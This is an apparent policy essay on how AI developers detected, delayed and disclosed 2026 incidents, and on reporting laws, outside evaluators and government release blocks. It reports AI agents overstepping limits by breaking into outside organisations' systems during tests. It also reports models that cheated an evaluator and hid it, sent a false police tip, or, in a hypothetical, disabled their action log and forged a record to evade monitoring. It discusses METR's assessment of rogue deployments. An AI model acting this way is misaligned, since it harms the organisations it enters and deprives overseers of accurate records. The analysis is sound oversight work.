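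The two employees' emails are relevant to the first delay because, with better monitoring, OpenAI might have learned in June what it learned in July. If the Times describes the exchange correctly, the executives accepted a greater risk of late detection to release earlier. The effect was similar to skipping a test, although their stated motive was to save time and the emails contain no sign that they wanted to avoid having to report a bad result.

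### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all security tests that day, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April.

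Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had provided the test environments, on 27 July, three days after detecting the cases. It told the public on 30 July, six days after detection. Detection had taken far longer, between 85 and 114 days for the earliest case, depending on when in April it happened.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, and a developer that considered only money might have tried. But Irregular would have had to know about the problem to fix it, and one of the victims was a security company that might have found traces of the intrusion later. After 21 July, journalists and officials were also likely to ask every developer whether its models had done the same. If they had found out that Anthropic was hiding something, it would have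 severely damaged the company's reputation for safety.

Reporting had also become less risky for Anthropic. A week earlier, it would have been the first company to admit such a thing, but OpenAI had since admitted a case that was worse in several respects. Anthropic listed the differences, including that it had found its own cases through a deliberate search. All these reasons fit the rule, but an outsider applying it on 24 July could not have predicted Anthropic's disclosure with much confidence. Its managers may also simply have thought that the victims ought to know.

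In July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, added two alignment failures to that explanation. The models had interpreted evidence in a way that suited them, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The first account already gave reason to suspect this, because it described a model that recognised a system was real and carried on. Anthropic also admitted in August that it had usually reviewed only a sample of the records from such tests, after the tests were over.

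The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a fourth case on 4 August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, so Anthropic could not have kept the case quiet.

### Cases that took months to reach the victims

On 18 July, five days before Anthropic's search began, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The July search looked for models that had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, so it would not have caught a model that was allowed online.

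OpenAI took about as long to inform the Australian government. On 18 June one of its agents got into a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). OpenAI discovered this in August, during a wider review of its models' behaviour, and notified officials on 10 September. The first notice was an email to a general inbox, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI повідомила уряди про злами, які здійснили її ШІ-агенти* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on the Financial Times.

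The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public on 23 September and said that OpenAI had taken far too long. OpenAI had found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged it should have notified the government sooner.

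A second Australian case followed within days. An OpenAI model had obtained unpublished fire statistics from a state agency in New South Wales, probably in June. OpenAI told the state government on 1 October and this time told the public the next day, perhaps because the first case had shown it how damaging a delay could be.

*OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that the agents also targeted websites of the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Education. Accounts differ on how serious this was. OpenAI said it had found no unauthorised access when its models collected information from the SEC and the Commerce Department's Census Bureau. By late September, it had notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents might have affected them.

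### Comparing the delays

The table lists the cases with usable dates. It gives a range when only the month of an event or its detection is known. A dash marks a missing detection date.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Detection to telling the public | Event to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, detected 19 July | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days | 9 days |
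| Anthropic's earliest case | 85–114 days | 3 days | 6 days | 88–117 days |
| Australian Medicare statistics | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | 23–53 days | 84 days |
| New South Wales fire statistics | — | — | — | 93–122 days |
| False tip in Philadelphia | — | — | — | 81 days |

Slow detection accounts for nearly all of the time that Anthropic's first victim didn't know about the incident, and for between half and nine-tenths of the equivalent time in the Medicare case. Reporting deadlines do little to speed up detection.

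### Failure to look, misjudgement or concealment

Concealment means that people who understood a fault chose not to report it, whereas slow detection is usually a failure to look. Anthropic had the relevant records for about three months and found its April case within two days of starting a proper search. OpenAI likewise found the Medicare case once it began a wider review. Neither search needed evidence from the victims, so both companies could have found these cases much earlier.

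OpenAI's inaction in May and June was a different failure. Its staff looked and saw agents doing things they were not supposed to do, but they misjudged how serious this was or failed to tell the people who could have judged it. More monitoring might not have helped, because the monitoring tool had worked. OpenAI has since promised rules on which model behaviour staff must report upwards and who may stop a test. These rules address the failure directly, but they will help only if the people with the authority to stop a test use it when a release is due.

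OpenAI came closest to concealment in the weeks between August and 10 September. It told Hugging Face about its agents within a day, but took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government. Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in, while the Australian government apparently knew nothing. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI reported quickly only when it was likely to be found out.

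The difference also has more innocent explanations. The break-in at Hugging Face was much more serious, since the agents had reached 41 of its servers and copied private code. In August OpenAI was working through many older records to establish what its agents had done at dozens of organisations. A company that notifies so many at once may well send an important message to a general inbox. Negligence seems more likely than deliberate concealment, because if OpenAI had meant to hide the case from Australia, it probably wouldn't have written to the government at all.

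After writing to the government, OpenAI did not tell the public for another 13 days, and Albanese announced the news before it did. This delay is easier to defend, because a website's owner may want time to investigate a weakness before it becomes public, and can reasonably expect to decide when to announce it.

### How well the threshold rule did

The rule can be applied to five of these decisions. The table's second column is a rough judgement of how likely discovery looked to the developer at the time.

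| Decision | Chance that others would find out | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June: agents moving through its network | Low, since only staff could see it | Silence | OpenAI said nothing and continued the test |
| OpenAI, 6 July: a hole in JFrog's software | Moderate, since others use the software | A confidential report, which costs little | OpenAI told JFrog within a day |
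| OpenAI, 20 July: the break-in at Hugging Face | Nearly certain | Immediate disclosure | OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next |
| Anthropic, 24 July: three break-ins | Uncertain, since the victims had not noticed but others were asking | Unclear | Anthropic told the victims in three days and the public in six |
| OpenAI, August: the Medicare website | Low | Silence or delay | OpenAI told the government after 10 to 40 days |

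The predictions look accurate, but anyone who already knows what happened can choose probabilities that fit. A fair test would need estimates written down before the company decided. The first prediction may also be right for the wrong reason. The on-call staff apparently thought the test could safely continue, and nothing suggests they considered whether an outsider would find out.

The incidents give a rough idea of how often victims discover such intrusions themselves. The five cases in the table of delays involve seven organisations, counting all three of Anthropic's victims. Only one of the seven, Hugging Face, is known to have noticed unaided, a rate of about 14%. That is below the 25% threshold in the earlier example, so a developer with the same costs would usually save money by keeping quiet.

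Seven organisations are far too few for a reliable figure. The real share may be lower, because nobody can count the intrusions that neither side noticed. The total chance of discovery is higher than this share, since employees, investigators and journalists can also expose a fault. Even so, the figure suggests that most victims are unlikely to expose a developer's fault on their own.

### What one company's disclosure did to the others

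Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the intruders. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to start its search two days later. By 26 August Meta had also disclosed that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, and by the end of September Google had reported a similar incident. Too little is known about Meta's and Google's cases to measure the three delays, but both companies admitted that their models had attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge.

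One company's disclosure can make others more likely to report. They learn what to search for, and outsiders start asking questions, which makes an unreported problem more likely to be discovered. Reporting is also less embarrassing when another company has already reported the same problem. In Dye's account of silence, a firm with bad news can hide among firms that have not tested. That became harder for large developers after Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in two days and urged others to do the same, because they could hardly claim that they had not had time to look.

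But the companies that might have followed OpenAI could also see that within ten weeks it faced a subpoena, a lawsuit and a public rebuke from a prime minister. Much of this was a response to the damage and the late notice, so prompt reporting would have avoided some of it. If developers conclude instead that admitting an incident leads to legal action, they may report fewer incidents. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents anyway, but Anthropic at least did so before most of these consequences were visible.

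OpenAI also became more cautious about its next release. It had already delayed its Astra model in August, and in late September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Times report. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

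This is the only case here in which a developer reported a fault before anyone outside the company could have encountered it. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and would have had to explain its absence, but it could have given a vaguer reason. It lost some sales and some of its lead by the decision, though a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Several attorneys general were watching OpenAI, so releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests would have been unusually dangerous for it. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have done the same a year earlier.

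### The incidents nobody has found

All these figures come from incidents that somebody discovered, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance each month of finding each undiscovered incident. It will take five months on average to find one. But six months after a group of incidents, the developer will have found only about 74% of them, and finding those will have taken an average of 2.9 months. Someone who looked only at the known cases would conclude that detection takes little more than half as long as it really does.

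The 2026 incidents have the same problem. A count made in December will not include an April intrusion that the developer takes a year to find. It will also leave out any intrusion that the developer found and successfully concealed, so the known cases may make concealment look rarer than it is.

Counting incidents is an equally poor way to compare companies. OpenAI has disclosed more than ten, which could mean that its models behave worse, that it has searched more of its records, or both. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, blames careless security and training at OpenAI but thinks other AI companies are not much better. A company that has never searched its records has nothing to report and will look the safest. Before comparing two companies' incidents, an outsider should therefore ask how many records each has searched, which kinds of test or internal use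 the records came from, and what the company was looking for.

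## Choosing reporting duties and outside checks

Most of the organisations that AI agents entered in 2026 did not notice, so they depended on what the developer looked for and chose to tell them. A reporting duty removes part of that choice. Whoever writes one must decide what a developer has to report, to whom and how fast, who checks the report, and what the penalty is for not complying.

Four arrangements take different approaches to reporting duties and outside checks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws about catastrophic risks from frontier models. The EU's AI Act covers much more, and its code of practice explains how signatories can meet the act's duties for the most capable models. The fourth is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

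| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Voluntary |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities | A committee of the company's own board |
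| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | None; companies should fix problems "promptly" |
| Internal use | Yes, with summaries every three months | Yes, in the company's safety framework | Partly, in the developer's report on the model | Controls apply during training and deployment |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Only as background to a serious incident | Any unintended access counts as a problem, but no outsider need hear of it |
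| Who checks | The attorney general, after the fact | The new office and the attorney general | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | An outside auditor that the company picks |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | None |

The state laws may not last in their current form. Members of Congress have already tried to override state rules on AI, while Trump still opposes a federal law to replace them (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

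### What a developer must report

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, either after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

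Under these definitions, an agent that breaks into a company's servers and copies private code may not have caused a reportable incident. The agents that entered Hugging Face injured nobody. But Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the UN's scientific panel found OpenAI's agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the deception but not the break-in.

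New York's legislature first passed a broader bill in 2025. It covered failures of a developer's controls and models acting without a user's request, when either gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That would have included many near misses, events that could have done serious damage but did not. The governor negotiated changes before signing, and the final act closely follows California's definitions. The two maximum fines also fell, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

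The one advantage of a narrow definition is that it limits the number of reports. Agents often get round small restrictions, and an office that received a report each time would soon stop reading them. But most of what people learned about runaway agents in 2026 came from events that fell short of a catastrophe. A workable compromise would require a company to report promptly whenever a model reaches an outside system without permission, and to submit a monthly count of the cases that stayed within its own systems.

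State laws also rely on the companies' own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company can break the law by failing to keep its own commitments, but it can avoid that risk by committing to less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria because laws increasingly rely on them and it was unclear what they commit companies to do.

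### Who should hear about it

If a developer's model enters another organisation's systems, none of the four arrangements requires the developer to tell that organisation. This is a serious gap. California lets members of the public report incidents to the state, but they can only report incidents they notice.

Developers also have reason not to report their mistakes to a regulator that can punish them. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of errors and near misses, while the aviation regulator handles penalties. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. SB 53 has no similar waiver, although it exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

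Secrecy is harder to judge when the recipient of the information could also use it. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments, messages and software updates, and had told the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

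None of the four arrangements has a rule for reporting these weaknesses, which are not faults in an AI model. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders cannot check this claim while the details are secret, but publishing them could help criminals long before banks and phone makers replace the weak methods.

The NSA is an obvious body to tell, because it has the expertise to understand the findings and it protects American government systems. But it also intercepts foreign communications, and an unrepaired weakness can help with that. So a bank in Frankfurt that relies on the same cryptography might reasonably want another body to be told as well.

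The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, secrecy is useful only if somebody makes repairs before others make the same discoveries. The companies should then also tell the people who maintain the affected standards and software, in confidence, and agree with them on a date for telling everyone else. The NSA could ask for a later date but should not set it alone.

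The same reasoning applies to ordinary faults in models. The affected party should hear first because it can limit the damage. A regulator needs to know soon afterwards, and other developers need enough detail to check for the same fault. Public disclosure can usually wait until the fault is repaired, as long as there is a deadline.

### How fast

Developers usually can't report an incident both quickly and completely, so the EU's code asks for several reports. A developer sends the first within two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers that have not signed the code, such as Meta, must still report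 serious incidents "without undue delay" under the act.

Neither state's deadline would have done much to speed up detection in the 2026 cases, because both start only once the developer knows of a problem. A law could instead set a deadline for the search itself, such as requiring developers to examine the records of every agent run within 30 days. Anthropic's search in July took about a day, so this would not be an excessive burden for a company of its size.

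### One fault under four sets of rules

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased model internally and asks it to speed up some code. On 1 March 2027, staff discover that the model switched off the program recording its actions, then wrote a false record to hide this. Nobody was harmed, and the model never left the company's network. The developer plans to release the model in April in Europe and the United States.

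The developer would first have to decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it thinks so, it must tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. If it decides that the model was just taking a clumsy shortcut, it need not send either state an incident report. The episode might still appear in the next quarterly summary for California, which could be almost three months away.

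The EU would receive no incident report, because nobody suffered serious harm. The AI Office should learn of the behaviour in April, from the risk report that signatories of the code submit when they release a model. Under the Joint Commitment, the internal team would have to fix the problem, and the board committee would hear about it at an unspecified date.

Small changes to the story change these results a good deal, as the table shows. In the last column, the model breaks into a clinic's booking system during the same test, but does not try to hide it and injures nobody.

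| Arrangement | Deception during an ordinary task | Deception in a test designed to provoke it | Open break-in at a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 4 March, if the risk is materially higher | No incident report | No incident report |
| SB 53 | 16 March, if the risk is materially higher | No incident report | No incident report |
| EU AI Act and code | In the model report, in April | In the model report, in April | 6 March, if the breach is serious |
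| Joint Commitment | To the board, no date | To the board, no date | To the board, no date |

The exception for tests designed to provoke deception makes sense, because otherwise a developer would have to report its best safety research as emergencies. But the developer designs the tests and decides afterwards what they were for. An outsider who had read the test plan in advance could settle whether a test was designed to provoke deception.

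In the last column, data-protection law might require the clinic to warn its patients, but the clinic has to find out first. Its best hope of finding out is that the AI Office or the developer contacts it.

### What outside evaluators can see

Someone has to check whether developers report what they should. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the most ambitious independent check on developers' internal use of AI attempted so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also supplied confidential information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

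METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months. The incidents of the summer suggest that the warning was reasonable. A customer testing the released models could not have reached the same conclusion, because much of the evidence concerned the companies' own monitoring.

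The companies could not veto the report, but they could influence it in other ways. A company could leave silently until it approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Readers can therefore trust the main conclusion more than the absence of bad news about any one company.

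In October Anthropic began giving evaluators the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman had both promised in September. According to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

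OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Each evaluator gets the access it needs for a specific project. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can choose its own priorities within it. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, has a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.

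A project of this kind can examine a subject in depth, but an evaluator limited to a fixed project may miss a related fault outside its scope. The table compares the terms.

| Arrangement | What evaluators see | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | Internal models and selected confidential information | Any confidential information; the company could also leave silently |
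| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Information in categories agreed beforehand |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

A small team can miss a rare fault even with generous access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July involved break-ins. An evaluator who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and one who read 10,000 would have had about a 36% chance. Evaluators therefore need to search the complete records with their own software, and somebody has to make sure that the records are complete.

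### Who pays, who publishes and who can stop anything

In November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

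Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the removals were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since a report that helped competitors speed up would work against safety. But readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust. METR was at least allowed to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and to list the important topics it could not discuss, which is a better rule than the pilot's.

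Under the permanent arrangement, Сизов reports, METR may also say whether it considers a removal justified, as long as it does not reveal the information. Under a more unusual restriction in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also makes frank conversations with employees less useful.

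An evaluator can depend on a company for access as well as money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should be financially and operationally independent of it. Yet an evaluator who needs access has to stay on good terms with whoever grants it, and METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small, its staff have close social ties to the people they assess, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them.

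METR has found things out and told the public, so this criticism is too harsh if that counts as a check. It is right if a check has to be someone who can intervene. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But a bank supervisor's powers come from law, and the bank cannot make the supervisor leave. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, says that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

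No evaluator in these arrangements can halt a training run or a release. The most useful power short of that would be the right to alert a regulator immediately, without the developer's permission, when the developer ignores a dangerous fault. A private evaluator could have this right without making any decisions about the model.

Governments could also do the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank in California, reviewed a proposed American framework that would rely on a new industry of private assessors. It said that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent. The framework also required a government test before release, but developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so the test's value would depend on having enough people to run it.

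### What a breach costs

California's highest fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion. New York's highest fine for a repeated violation equals about 23 minutes of that revenue. A developer could commit several violations at once, and a court case brings bad publicity, but the fine itself hardly changes a developer's threshold for reporting.

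The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover equals eleven days' revenue if revenue is steady, but the act counts turnover in the previous financial year, so the fine is much smaller relative to current revenue for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion. If that quarter was typical of the year, 3% of its 2025 turnover would be about $170 million, which is less than one day's revenue a year later. In the earlier example, a fine of this size would lower the threshold from 25% to about 18%. Basing the fine on current revenue would bring the threshold closer to the roughly 5% that the EU presumably intended.

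The Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. This favours a developer that kept few records, unless failing to keep records is also a breach. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

The Joint Commitment includes no fines. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive customers and would be a natural choice to punish a company for breaking a public promise.

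Private lawsuits may cost developers more than any of these fines. The class action over the Hugging Face break-in alleges that OpenAI violated California's law against computer intrusion, and it cites SB 53 to reject the defence that the agents acted on their own. If this argument succeeds, developers will have a strong reason to prevent break-ins. They may also become more careful about what they admit, so courts should treat a prompt report as a reason for leniency.

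### Protection for staff who report faults

Employees can expose a fault that no evaluator has looked for, and they can say whether managers knew about it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the complaint.

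The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer who works on chips and happens to see an alarming message. California's general whistleblower law may protect the engineer for reporting a suspected breach of law, but many dangerous things are legal. Neither law is designed to protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

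New York's general labour law protects a wider group, including former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that a company's conduct creates a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can also protect someone who goes public, for instance after the authorities fail to act on a report in time. The EU rules would probably give little help to an engineer in San Francisco. None of the four layers of the Joint Commitment deals with staff who raise the alarm.

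Protection from dismissal is of limited use if management can ignore an employee's warning, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did when two employees wrote to them about monitoring. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording every important decision in writing before anyone acts on it. The record would name the person who decided and include any objections and the response to them. A supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see only a summary without the objectors' names. This would make it much harder for a manager to claim later that nobody had objected. They also cite Toyota's production lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. An AI developer could give staff the same right to stop a security test with little disruption, since most tests can resume the next morning.

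### Whether companies can police themselves

Supporters of self-regulation can point out that it has produced the deepest outside access so far. Four competitors voluntarily showed METR their internal models, and OpenAI voluntarily admitted four evaluators. Trump himself argued that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. Companies can also change a voluntary rule in a week, while Congress can fall behind. House Speaker Mike Johnson has already called the findings of a congressional task force on AI obsolete.

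Self-regulation may also be the only option available. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* notes that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have created a state division to write and enforce standards, until industry opposition led to drastic changes. It argues that politicians could find a self-regulatory model easier to accept. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Joint Commitment in many ways a positive step but acknowledges that it leaves other questions unanswered. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that almost all of the fifty older safeguards they examined began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision itself began by agreement among the banks.

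A paper from the Hoover Institution is more pessimistic about regulation in general. It argues that problems of verification and self-interest limit how well any system can govern AI development, and that some approaches would do more harm than good. But self-regulation has both problems too. If a state with search warrants cannot find out what a developer is doing, an auditor invited by the developer is unlikely to either.

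Several writers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have argued for binding rules. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warns of a race to the bottom in which some companies cut corners for profit and leave everyone else to deal with the consequences, and calls for enforceable standards for all companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want a law that gives a voice to civil society and to the people AI affects, none of whom signed the Joint Commitment. They reject the idea that the only options are industry-led rules and strict approval before release.

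OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators are good evidence for Brookings's side. On 12 September, when alarm about the summer's incidents was at its height, Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's. Nine weeks later, OpenAI said that a set of limited projects fulfilled its commitments under the vaguer Joint Commitment. It did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes that the projects will lead to something better, and they may, but nobody outside the company can require that.

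Some developers now ask for binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes internal tests, independent assessment and mandatory government testing for the most advanced models, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. A large company can afford these measures more easily than a small one, so the rules Microsoft supports could also help it compete. Still, the proposal divides the work sensibly. Companies and evaluators can keep improving the tests, which change too quickly to be set by statute. The law is better suited to protecting commitments that a company is tempted to withdraw when a release is late, such as the deadline for a report, the evaluator's right to publish and the employee's right to speak.

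## Giving a government the power to block a release

A developer that has to report faults still decides when to release its model. Under an approval regime, it cannot release the model until a government consents, as with new drugs and aircraft in most countries. The United States has no such law for frontier models. But in June 2026 its government forced two models off the market and limited the launch of a third, which provides some evidence of how this power works in practice.

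### The parts of an approval regime

A law has to define which models need approval. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a threshold of 10²⁵, which ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach in about 29 days. This measure is convenient because a developer knows the number in advance. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and better methods keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large developers instead of particular models. A developer could then not escape review by keeping one model just below the threshold.

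The law also has to list the dangers to test for, because each needs its own test. A model that is poor at hacking may still be good at designing a pathogen. Evaluators can test a model with or without its safeguards. Including them makes sense for a hosted model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them.

Whoever relies on these tests will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an agency reviews 100 models, five of which would do serious harm, and its tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It then blocks four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, so about 70% of its blocks are mistakes. Blocking may still be worthwhile. If each mistaken block costs $500 million in delayed benefits, the agency does more good than harm as long as each dangerous release it stops would have cost more than about $1.2 billion. But a company whose model is blocked would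 have good reason to suspect an error, and it needs a quick way to prove one.

A deadline's effect depends mostly on what happens when the agency misses it. If the developer may then release the model, an understaffed agency approves models by default. If the developer must keep waiting, officials can block a model by doing nothing, without giving a reason. A law could allow one extension, after which the agency must decide or go to court.

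An appeal against a block requires written reasons from the government and a judge who is allowed to see the secret evidence. It also has to be fast, since the model may be obsolete if the court takes a year to decide.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, includes some of what a government would need to block a release. Its classified test measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. Developers can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. The government can then review a qualifying model for up to 30 days before trusted partners, which the developer helps choose, get early access. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

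The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so it has no procedure for refusing a release. It also has no appeal process, and it states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. It leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which soon mattered more than the disclaimer.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic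 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no details and that officials had presented their evidence only orally. It warns that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

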